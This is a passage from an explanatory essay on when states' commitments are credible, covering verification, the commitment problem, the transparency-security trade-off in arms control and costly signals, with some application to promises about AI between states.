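# Judging international commitments: is compliance observable, violation costly and reversal hard?

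## What makes a promise between states believable

In international politics, a commitment is a stated promise to do or not do a specific thing. A government might announce, for example, that it will not build missiles able to reach a neighbour's capital within minutes. The neighbour then has to decide how much to rely on that promise. If it trusts the promise and cuts its defences, but the missiles are built anyway, it may have to accept whatever terms it is offered. If it ignores a promise the other side meant to keep, it pays for weapons nobody needed and quite possibly provokes the other side into building the missiles it feared. Governments have faced this choice over nuclear test bans, troop limits and alliance guarantees, and now face it over promises about artificial intelligence.

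*Compliance* is doing what the commitment requires. *Verification* is how others check compliance, using either methods both sides agreed to, such as factory inspections, or methods one side uses alone, such as satellites. A state can go back on its word by *covert violation*, breaking the commitment while claiming to keep it, or by *open withdrawal*, announcing that it is leaving the commitment, lawfully or not. The two need different remedies because inspectors may well find a hidden missile, but they cannot stop a government from sending them home and building missiles openly.

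A *credible commitment* is one that others have good reason to expect the state to keep. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its lead in AI, uses a slightly different definition, under which a commitment is credible when adversaries believe it. The paper adds that game theorists also require adversaries to believe it because keeping it will be the rational choice when the time comes. A rival can believe a false promise or doubt a sound one, so anyone deciding whether to rely on a promise should look at the reasons for expecting the state to keep it.

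### Why the announcement settles little

The government could make the missile announcement without giving anything up, which makes it what is usually called *cheap talk*. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives a precise argument for discounting such statements. He models a dispute in which only State B knows how much harm a war would do to it. State A makes a single demand, which B can either accept or fight over. A larger demand would gain A more if B accepted it but carries a greater risk of war, so A picks the demand that best balances the two. Suppose B can make any statement it likes before A chooses. Fearon proves that, so long as A does not pick its demand at random, the statement changes neither the demand nor the risk of war. If some statement did earn a softer demand, B would make it regardless of how much harm war would do to it, so A would learn nothing from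 it.

The missile case is similar, since a government that plans to build missiles in secret has at least as much reason to announce restraint as one that has dropped the idea. But the result applies to contests in which the speaker always gains when the listener holds back. Fearon thinks talking would probably solve the problem where each side would attack only if it expected the other to. Patell and Guest also give some weight to what officials say consistently over a long period, as noisy evidence of what they want.

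### No court, no police

Inside a country, people who distrust each other can still sign contracts because courts can enforce them. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, points out that the legal "right" to be sued gives corporations the power to make a promise, since a bank will lend to a firm that it can take to court.

Great powers have no comparable privilege in matters of security. Fearon calls their situation *anarchy*, in the technical sense that no authority exists to police their agreements. A tribunal may rule against a great power, but it cannot enforce the ruling itself. Treaties can still provide for monitoring and dispute settlement, and Guzman, in *Design of International Agreements*, argues that leaving these procedures out makes a commitment less credible, because they help to identify and publicise violations. The procedures are useful, but someone else still has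 to impose the penalty.

Anarchy cannot be the whole explanation, because it is always present and states still strike many bargains that hold. Fearon concedes this and looks for the particular situations in which the lack of enforcement makes bargains fail. His simplest example has two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Schelling argues that many agreements hold because cheating destroys trust, and with it future agreements worth more than the momentary gain. The prospect of future agreements does not help the gunslingers, because the one who trusts wrongly is killed.

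### The commitment problem

Promises about weapons can fail even when no state wants to betray another. A change in relative power is enough, because a promise that suited a state when it made it may no longer suit it afterward. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate Fearon's model of this problem.

Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1 a year. Each values a benefit next year at nine-tenths of the same benefit now, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. Each would now win a war with probability 0.5. A is growing, and from next year it would win with probability 0.8. Each side loses 1 by fighting, and the winner keeps the whole stream.

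1. Fighting today is worth 4 to each state (half of 10, less the cost). An even split for ever is worth 5 to each, so both prefer the split.
2. By next year, war would be worth 7 to A, which is more than the 5 it gets from the split. War would be worth only 1 to B, so B would put up with as little as 0.1 a year to avoid it. A therefore has every reason to drop the even split and demand 0.9.
3. B can see this coming. The most that A can do to keep B quiet is to hand over the entire prize this year, after which B expects 0.1 a year. To B that is worth 1.9 in total.
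4. B compares 1.9 with the 4 it expects from a war today, and attacks.

More generally, B attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is B's cost of war and δ is the weight that each state puts on the next period. Both states know they would do better with the even split, and neither lies. Fearon stresses that they understand each other's motives perfectly, and that B fears the settlement it would have to accept once A had grown stronger, not a future attack.

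Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a common mechanism behind this case and several others. Bargaining breaks down if the amount the growing side can secure by force rises from one period to the next by more than the two sides save by staying at peace. In the example, A's value for war rises from 4 to 7, or 6.3 after discounting, which is an increase of 2.3. Peace saves the two sides' costs of war, which total 2, so the condition is narrowly met. The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If A gained the same thirty percentage points over six years, at five points a year, the yearly increase after discounting would never exceed 0.05, far below the 2 saved by peace.

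Powell's condition also covers the gunslingers, since a state that talks when it could strike gives the other side the chance to strike first, which is itself a shift in power. It covers bargains over things that make their owner stronger, too. In Fearon's example, from 1939, the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they did not trust him to stop there once he had the advantage. Both sides had wanted to avoid the war that followed.

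The model explains less history than its neatness might suggest. On 1914, Fearon argues that German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and that a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans would have been so plainly unenforceable that there was no point in proposing it. But he doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, and thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one. The commitment problem is better treated as a strain on any promise that has to outlast a shift in power than as a forecast that the promise will fail. For the missile, the strain is greatest if the weapon would give its owner a large and sudden advantage, because building it would itself shift the balance of power.

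### Binding oneself

If a state's promise is hard to believe because the state will later be free to break it, the state can benefit from giving up some of that freedom. Schelling put this as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that the idea came to him as a graduate student while he was reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding text of game theory, without having read the book.

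His example is a man who wants to buy a house for $16,000 when it is worth $20,000 to him. Nobody will believe him if he just says he will go no higher. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has made his claim true by changing his own incentives. This works only if the seller knows about the bet and can't pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from it.

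Unlike the house buyer, who binds himself to get a better price from the seller, a state that makes a promise binds itself in the other side's favour. Schelling argues that a state may want to do this because some bargains are impossible otherwise. A kidnapper may want to release his prisoner, and the prisoner may gladly swear silence, but both need a way to make the oath binding. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. In the numerical example above, A gets 4 from the war but would have had 5 from the split, so it too would have gained from a way to bind itself. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to give away or limit some of its new strength to make its promises believable. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as a way of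 doing this.

### Showing intentions and changing incentives

A commitment can show what a state intends, and it can change what the state will later want or be able to do. Patell and Guest call the first conveying information and the second shaping the choice space. A government that opens its budget and lets foreign officers question its engineers shows something about its plans for the missile. A government that demolishes its only rocket-engine plant changes what it can do, whatever its plans are. A single act often has both effects. A public promise, for example, gives some evidence of intentions and also puts the government's reputation at stake.

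A rival that doubts whether the government means what it says may need only good evidence that it does. Such evidence does little to reassure a rival that believes the present government but worries about what the state will want in ten years, when it may be stronger or have different leaders. Patell and Guest call these worries the *power shift* and *type shift* problems, and argue that advanced AI would sharpen both. If AI gave the United States an overwhelming advantage, other states might learn little about how it would then behave from its conduct today, while they can still constrain it. Patell and Guest think reassurance would be very hard if rivals were certain that such an advantage was coming, and more feasible if they were unsure, as they probably are.

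Better information about a state's intentions reassures other states only if they can accept those intentions. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted, because it was unwilling to give it to him.

### The three tests and where they come from

Someone who has to decide whether to rely on a state's commitment can put three tests to it:

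1. **Is compliance observable?** Outsiders can tell, reliably and in time to respond, whether the state is keeping the commitment.
2. **Is violation costly?** A state that broke the commitment would lose something it values because it broke it, over and above whatever it paid to make the promise.
3. **Is reversal hard?** A state that decided to abandon the commitment would need a long time, and a lot of money or effort, to get the forbidden capability into usable form.

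No established framework seems to combine these three tests under one name. They come from separate literatures that overlap in places. *Committing to Peace in the Donbas*, an article on Ukraine, draws on work by Hartzell and Hoddie (2005) that classifies "observable, costly signals" of commitment in civil wars. That phrase covers the first two tests but not the third. Schelling's essay contains the basic ideas behind all three in different places but doesn't present them as a set.

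The test of observability draws on research into arms control verification and on contract theory. Schelling noted that compliance can be hard to observe in everyday bargains. Someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot, for example, cannot check how the voter voted and may have to pay according to who won. Two states may likewise have to base their agreement on something they can see, even if it is not exactly what they care about.

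The question of whether violation is costly comes from research on signalling and reputation, which covers what a state can put at risk to make its promises believable. States have no court to enforce these promises, so any substitute would have to come from the cost of breaking them.

The test of whether reversal is hard draws on Schelling's discussion of the irreversible sacrifice of freedom and the work of Fearon and Powell on shifting power. Patell and Guest take the idea to its limit with *foreclosure guarantees*, their term for actions that would make breaking the promise difficult or impossible. Powell's result also suggests why time is a sensible measure of how hard reversal is. If a state needs five years to rebuild what it gave up, the balance of power will shift slowly enough for others to respond, but they may not have time if it needs only five weeks.

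## Can others see whether the promise is kept?

A government can keep a promise and still not reassure anyone if outsiders cannot tell that it is doing so. For example, a government might promise not to build missiles that can reach a neighbour's capital within minutes. The neighbour's chance of checking this depends on several factors, and a promise can do well on most of them but fail on one.

### The parts of observability

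Whether others can see that a promise is kept depends first on its wording. "Within minutes" could mean five minutes or twenty-five, and a missile's flight time depends on where its owner stations it, so the two governments could argue for years about a missile that both can see. A ban on ground-launched missiles with a range above 300 kilometres would leave them less to argue about. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe how the great powers agreed between the world wars to limit the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of their large warships, all of which an outsider can measure. The same governments also looked for "offensive" weapons to limit, but according to the paper's online appendix, each insisted that the weapons it relied on most were defensive, and they never agreed on a definition.

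A violation must also leave signs that outsiders can detect. In the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited silos and submarines rather than the missiles inside them, because American satellites could reliably detect these launchers but not the missiles. The limits therefore didn't cover spare missiles in a warehouse.

The chance of catching a violation means little unless one also knows how long the violator needs to complete it. A battleship took years to build, so foreign intelligence services had many chances to notice one and plenty of time to respond. If a government could assemble a banned missile in six weeks, even a thorough yearly inspection would probably come too late.

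False alarms are another problem. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and their seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors could visit the site, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach about AI, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. False alarms also weaken the reason to comply, because a state that expects to be punished for earthquakes mistaken for tests gains less by not testing.

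Outsiders also need to know who is responsible. A battleship in a navy's own dockyard clearly belongs to that navy, but it may be harder to tell who is behind a forbidden project split among firms in several countries. Even a government that is sure of its facts may be unable to convince others, because publishing the evidence would expose its spies or the abilities of its satellites. Treaties can help by providing evidence that governments can share. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, give the example of the Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew observation aircraft over each other's territory. The United States used information from these flights in responding to Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014, and could show such material to allies and adversaries without revealing its own intelligence sources.

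### Watching from outside and going inside

A state can check compliance alone using tools such as satellites and seismometers, which arms controllers call *national technical means*. Methods that need the other side's cooperation include inspections, overflights and declarations of what it owns and where.

Outside monitoring has improved a great deal. Private companies now sell satellite images, and New Paradigms Forum's *Emerging Technologies and the Nuclear Weapons Arena* says the growth of this trade over the past decade or so has had real implications for arms control. Anyone can publish a commercial image, which makes it easier to convince others of what it shows. The United States and Russia also need outside monitoring more than before because New START expired on 5 February 2026. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) calls the treaty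 their final binding transparency framework.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) disputes the idea that better instruments make arms control easier. It argues that information good enough to check an agreement can also be useful to a spy.

### "We have none" and "we destroyed these"

Suppose the government owns forty of the forbidden missiles and promises to scrap them. It can lay them out in a field on a set date, where inspectors can count them and watch crews cut them up until all forty are destroyed.

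If the government instead claims to have no such missiles anywhere, inspectors have no event to watch. They can visit a hundred factories, find nothing, and still not know what is in the hundred-and-first. Their findings also go out of date, because a country that had no missile programme in March may start one in April. Even burning forty missiles leaves part of this problem, since it doesn't show that there were only forty.

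A search that finds nothing is evidence of compliance only to the extent that it would have found a violation. Suppose the neighbour thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a hidden programme exists. If inspectors would find an existing programme nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers that estimate to about 9 per cent. If they would find it only two times in ten, the estimate falls only to about 44 per cent. Similarly, in 2002 American intelligence agencies thought Iraq so skilled at concealment that they hardly expected to see direct evidence of weapons programmes, so its absence did little to change their minds.

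### Coe and Vaynman's model

States could save enormous sums by agreeing not to arm, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, cannot fully explain this, because a state that wanted to prove it was complying could let the other side inspect it. Their model is meant to explain why states don't allow this.

State A monitors State B, which might arm. In each period, A either attacks (or starts an arms race) or offers B a share of what they are disputing. If B accepts, it secretly decides whether to invest in new weapons. Under a deal, B does not invest and A rewards it with better terms. If A catches B investing, both go back to acting as they would without the deal.

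When A relies only on national technical means, a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

where

- δ is, as in Fearon's model, the weight that each state puts on the next period
- λ is the chance that one period's investment gives B the new weapons
- τ is the chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded
- S is the surplus, meaning what the two states together gain from having the deal
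- k is what B pays for one period's investment
- W is what B could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons
- V is what B could expect if the deal collapsed before it had them

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side is what B risks by cheating. A can offer B a reward of at most S for its restraint. B loses that reward if the weapons arrive, since everyone then knows, or if they don't arrive but A notices the attempt.

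With the invented values δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05, S = 2 and W − V = 4, the right-hand side is −0.05 + 0.38, or 0.33. The left-hand side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2, or 0.19 + 1.71τ. So τ, A's chance in each period of catching B in the act, must be at least 0.14 ÷ 1.71, which is only about 8 per cent.

That bar is surprisingly low because the condition concerns deterrence. If B cheated anyway and kept at it, it would have about a 58% chance of getting its weapons before A noticed. B holds back because the weapons would leave it only moderately better off than the deal does, and it would have to pay for the attempt and risk losing its reward. If A had misjudged B's motives, monitoring this thin would give it little protection.

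The required τ rises quickly if cheating is faster or more rewarding. With the other numbers unchanged, doubling λ to 0.2 raises it to about 0.22, and increasing W − V from 4 to 6 raises it to about 0.19. Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that a skilled nuclear state needs less watching if it promises to keep no more than a hundred weapons than if it promises to have none, because a few hidden bombs matter far more in the second case.

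### What else inspectors learn

If national technical means fall short, B can raise τ by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who come to look for missiles may also see how well B defends the base, what else it stores there and how badly it maintains its equipment. A would then do better in a war against B than it would have done before, and might prefer war to the deal. B needs some assurance against this, so Coe and Vaynman add a security requirement:

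1 + δW<sub>A</sub> − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

W<sub>A</sub> is what A could expect from a conflict while B is open to inspection. The left-hand side is the sum of what A could get by attacking with the help of what it has learned and what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. The right-hand side is the value of everything in dispute, now and in future, which comes to 20 when δ is 0.95. If the left-hand side is larger, no division of what is in dispute will keep both states in the deal.

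To continue the example, let V be 1 and W be 5, and let A expect 17 from a conflict if B stays closed. The security requirement then holds as long as W<sub>A</sub> is no more than about 18.65. Inspections that raised A's prospects from 17 to 18 would be tolerable, but raising them to 19 would make the deal unworkable. Even at 18, leaks from inspections could increase the amount of inspection the deal requires. If B's own prospects in a conflict fell from 1 to 0.5 at the same time, the surplus would shrink to 1.5 and the detection rate needed to deter B would rise from 0.08 to about 0.18.

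This is the *transparency–security trade-off*. Some level of access will satisfy both sides when the trade-off is mild, but when it is severe, any access that would convince A is unsafe for B. The obstacle is a commitment problem much like those Fearon described, except that here the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns.

Coe and Vaynman prove that without the trade-off, the two states could always make a deal, however strong B's temptation to cheat. Even if B could arm very fast and A could respond only slowly, perfect monitoring would let A see B cheat at once and respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. A would be no worse off for having signed, and both would save money for as long as the deal lasted. The monitoring never has to be perfect, because B also gains from the deal and wants to keep it.

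The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors must look for and what is near it. Fissile material, which forms the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, is made slowly in a few large plants. Turning that material into a weapon is quicker, and a state could do it at many military bases and pass it off as ordinary explosives testing. A ban on making the material therefore needs much less intrusive inspections than a ban on using it in weapons.

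### Iraq after 1991

Coe and Vaynman apply the model to three historical periods, beginning with the inspections after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. In their account, the United States invaded in 2003 largely to stop programmes that were no longer running.

Only inspectors with access to everything could have established whether Iraq was keeping its promise. National technical means, such as satellites, could not have reassured Washington. Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon before 1991 without American intelligence realising how close, and it still had the experts. It also went on hiding most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

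Giving inspectors access to everything was dangerous for Saddam. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with the plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. Almost all of the obstruction took place at sites like these. Coe and Vaynman take most of this evidence from an article by Koblentz (2018).

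American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof of guilt, though some analysts suggested that Saddam might be worried about his own safety. So a state's refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of cheating than it looks. The model also fits this case poorly, because it assumes that each side knows everything about the other's situation except whether it is secretly arming, and Washington did not know how much inspections frightened Saddam.

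Other scholars explain the case differently. Debs and Monteiro argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq was no longer pursuing these weapons. Coe and Vaynman answer that enough inspectors could have watched every possible site continuously, and that the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched this thoroughly after the invasion at modest cost. That shows such a search was physically possible, but the Survey Group worked in an occupied country and did not need Saddam's consent. A more familiar explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. Koblentz found no evidence for this and a good deal against it.

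The boldest claim is that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. This assumes that Washington cared most about the weapons. The American campaign to overthrow Saddam is the best evidence for the trade-off, but it also gives reason to doubt that proof of disarmament would have satisfied the people running it.

The Iraqi case also suggests that it is not enough to have a neutral body carry out the inspections and report only whether the state is complying. The UN inspectors were supposed to be such a body. A neutral inspector helps only if both sides trust it to report what it finds about compliance and keep everything else secret.

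### Warships, aircraft and armies between the wars

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 held down competition in large warships until the mid-1930s without any inspections. Capital ships, the biggest in a fleet, were easy to monitor this way because navies built them over several years, usually in the open, and no one could mistake a half-built battleship for a cargo vessel. British naval officials wrote that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships and the size of their guns. Their American counterparts considered the capital ship "easy to count and difficult to hide", and the French made much the same point. A navy could have cheated by a few hundred tons, but nobody thought this would matter.

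The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but reached no agreement. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army in weeks. Inspectors could have dealt with this problem. The Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament closely after 1919, and both the British and the French believed the supervision had worked. France wanted similar inspections in any general agreement.

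Britain refused because it wanted to hide how weak it was. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. American officials similarly worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the Philippines' defences.

The American fear fits the model well, but the British one fits less neatly. British ministers feared that France, a friendly power, would see how little Britain's guarantee against a German attack was worth and lose faith in it. Disappointing an ally is a real drawback of openness, but in the model the harm comes from an inspecting state that decides to attack.

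In the conference transcripts and internal papers they read, Coe and Vaynman found little support for the alternative explanation that governments limited warships because they wanted to restrain offensive weapons. They acknowledge that the powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, military and civilian, which spies could have checked easily enough. Their model leaves this option aside, and no one was willing to give up cars and lorries to make tanks easier to count.

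### The superpowers

American and Soviet officials understood the trade-off early. A 1951 CIA estimate noted that freer inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would also expose more American secrets. Its conclusions about who would learn more were mixed. Because Soviet society was so closed, the United States stood to gain more incidental information, such as the state of the Soviet economy, but the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" in atomic research. In 1959 the Soviet government told the United Nations that inspectors who arrived before disarmament was complete might collect information harmful to a state's security.

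Coe and Vaynman compare two negotiations over similar limits. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, bombers and missile defences, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials had privately concluded that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either, but they saw no other way to check compliance. By 1972 American satellites could count Soviet silos, Washington dropped its demand for inspections, and the two sides signed SALT I. Their example of a deal with inspections is the INF Treaty of 1987, which the two governments accepted once both had decided that restricted access would reveal little.

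The comparison between 1964 and 1972 is imperfect because the Soviet Union had fewer weapons in 1964 and also objected that a freeze would lock in its inferiority. The quarrels over inspection cannot always be taken at face value either. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and lose moral standing.

Another explanation is domestic politics. Daley draws on Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which opponents of a test ban emphasized that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The physics was sound, but whether anyone could do it undetected depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents chose the assumptions that suited them. Coe and Vaynman reply that without the trade-off, governments could have agreed to enough inspection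 to satisfy the most suspicious politician. That reply holds for honest doubters, but not for opponents who want no treaty, because they can always demand more inspection.

States may also avoid limits because they expect to win the race. Peczeli (2024) treats arms control as a form of competition, and argues that great powers have invested so heavily in new technologies that cooperation over them has become almost impossible to separate from the search for military advantage. Coe and Vaynman respond to such arguments that even a state set on superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible.

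It is harder to judge how severe the trade-off was without looking at whether the talks succeeded. Egel and Vaynman note that Soviet leaders changed their minds in the mid-1980s about how much secrecy they needed. They had earlier feared that openness to Western audiences would make their own people doubt the system, a worry more about political survival than about missiles. If severity depends on what leaders happen to believe, an analyst who knows how the talks ended can too easily judge the trade-off mild when they produced a treaty and severe when they failed. The arms races in the three cases make up almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not show how much of the arms racing the trade-off caused.

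### Telling weapons from civilian goods

One way around this problem is to predict from a technology's characteristics which agreements states could check. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, do this for technologies with both military and civilian uses, as nearly all technologies have. Their first factor, *distinguishability*, is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether its makers develop it differently for military use, where and how its owners deploy it, and how fast they could convert one version into the other. Their second factor, *integration*, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. It matters because inspectors checking a widely used technology will also see much else.

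Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 technologies used in modern arms. They counted some more than once because the technology changed so much over time, which makes 29 cases in all.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range rockets since 1970, satellites before 1970 | States can often check from outside, and restrict any inspections: warships, aircraft, artillery |
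| **Hard to tell apart** | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them: nuclear technology | "Dead zone", where inspections are both necessary and intolerable: cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970 |

Their account of rockets challenges the comparison between the 1964 freeze talks and SALT I. American satellites had already found the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962, but analysts could not tell space rockets from nuclear missiles because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for both. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still stood on well-known open pads. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts easily told the two apart and attributed this to the rockets, with little mention of better satellites. The two explanations are compatible, since the United States still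 had to photograph the silos. But the case suggests that a state can make its promises easier to check by changing how it builds and bases its forces, even if satellites don't improve.

The same nuclear plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to tell a peaceful programme from a weapons programme. States could tolerate these inspections because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they did not mention any wider military risk. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

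States restricted inspectors or did without them when they limited warships, aircraft and other equipment that is easy to recognise but present everywhere. In eight of these sixteen cases, they agreed limits with no cooperative monitoring. In seven others, they let inspectors in but restricted their access. The Korean Armistice, for instance, allowed inspectors to count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

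The strongest evidence for the dead zone comes from weapons that destroy satellites. In 1967 the United States accepted a ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit, with no provision for verification, because it was confident it could recognise a Soviet orbital weapon. In the 1970s human spaceflight shifted to space stations and other craft capable of many kinds of rendezvous in orbit, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When talks on banning anti-satellite weapons began in 1978, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. The talks stalled in 1979, and two further rounds in the 1980s also failed.

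Poor relations do not easily explain this. The same two governments signed the SALT II missile agreement in June 1979, while the satellite talks were making no progress, and the Soviet Union did not invade Afghanistan until that December. In the late 1980s they again agreed on missiles but not on satellites. Because the rivals and the dates are the same, this comparison is a better test than most in this literature. Some of the supporting documents deserve more suspicion, though. A 1984 report to Congress that called a comprehensive ban impossible to verify came from the Reagan administration, which was then rejecting Soviet proposals for limits.

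The theory also makes firmer predictions at its extremes than in the middle. For technologies with one difficulty but not the other, Vaynman and Volpe expect an agreement to be hard but possible, so either a treaty or a failure would fit. They partly address this by looking at what kind of monitoring states chose. The dead zone has one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, which they discount because of its serious verification problems. They expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone too, although Daley thinks the largest training runs are visible enough to monitor for now.

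Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit how a technology may be used when they cannot check who owns it. A promise not to attack satellites is easier to check than a promise not to own anything that could attack one. But the other side learns of a violation only after it has lost a satellite.

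## What does a violator lose?

Detection alone does not stop anyone from breaking a promise. A government that wants forbidden missiles, and knows its neighbour will notice them, may well go ahead if it expects only an angry statement in response.

The *violation cost* of a promise is what a government would lose by breaking it, which people often confuse with what it spent to make the promise. Suppose a government closes its missile programme and spends $1 billion paying off the engineers. If a new leader later wants the missiles, the money is gone whether he builds them or not, so it gives him no reason to hold back. If the government had instead deposited the $1 billion with a bank in a third country, to be returned after ten years without missiles, a new leader who built them during that time would lose the money.

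### Four kinds of cost

Research on costly signals long used two categories from Fearon (1997), sunk costs and tied hands. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) points out that these differ both in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the state does later. He names the other two combinations *reducible costs* and *installment costs*.

| | The state bears it whatever it does later | It depends on what the state does later |
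|---|---|---|
| **Falls now** | Sunk cost: building a nuclear base in an ally's country | Reducible cost: evacuating families from a base that war would put in danger |
| **Falls later** | Installment cost: running the base year after year | Tied hands: votes lost by a leader who makes a public threat and backs down |

The distinction matters because one action, such as maintaining a base, can carry several kinds of cost. Construction is a sunk cost, but Quek estimates that running a single NATO nuclear base costs about $260 million a year, and an ally deciding how far to trust the United States will look at both. The evacuation example comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy moved the families of American personnel out of Guantánamo Bay. That was a nuisance if nothing happened, but it would have made a war less costly. Shortly before he proposed a settlement,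 Khrushchev also received a Soviet intelligence report that American hospitals were preparing for casualties. He had just learned that American nuclear forces were on high alert too, so nobody can say how much the hospital report influenced him.

Tied hands bind a state because it suffers the loss only if it breaks its word. Reducible costs, such as the foreign deposit, also bind it, because a state that breaks its word loses the chance to recover what it paid. Sunk costs can only inform others about the state's intentions. Installment costs that the state cannot escape bind it no better, because it will owe them whether or not it keeps its word. If it can stop paying, the payments are themselves a promise, and Quek notes that something else may have to tie the state's hands to make that promise believable.

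When a state promises restraint, its sunk costs may not even show whether it is sincere. They are informative for threats, because a state that cares a great deal about a piece of territory will spend more to make its threats believable than one that is bluffing. With promises, the cheat may have more to gain. Suppose an honest government gains 8 from its neighbour's trust, while a dishonest one gains 12 because it gets the trust and then the missiles. The dishonest government would then be willing to spend any sum the honest one would. A deposit of 5, refunded unless the government is caught cheating, separates them better. The honest government loses nothing in the end, while a cheat who is sure to be caught is left with 7, less than the 8 it could have had by keeping its word. If the neighbour would catch the cheat only half the time, the deposit would have to be more than 8.

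### How the signals look to outsiders

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory. Quek described one kind of cost to each person and set it at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly". The participants then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat.

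| Average rating | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Only reducible costs made the threat more believable at both low and high levels. In the other three experiments, a low cost was no more convincing than none, which fits Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. High sunk costs and firmly tied hands did make the threat more believable. According to the paper's summary, installment costs did too, but the difference between a high cost and none could be due to chance (p = 0.147).

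In the no-cost column, X had incurred no cost and stood to lose nothing in any of the experiments, yet the average ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone seems to have moved ratings by 1.34 points, almost three times what high tied-hands costs added. It is therefore safer to compare ratings within a row than to rank the four mechanisms against each other.

Politicians seem to respond much as the public does. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved a country looked to them. But a convincing signal may not change what an opponent does. In an earlier experiment by Quek, people played a signalling game with incentives. Those with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents gave way just as often without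 the signal as with it. All these studies concern resolve or threats, so they are at best indirect evidence about promises of restraint.

### The other side stops complying

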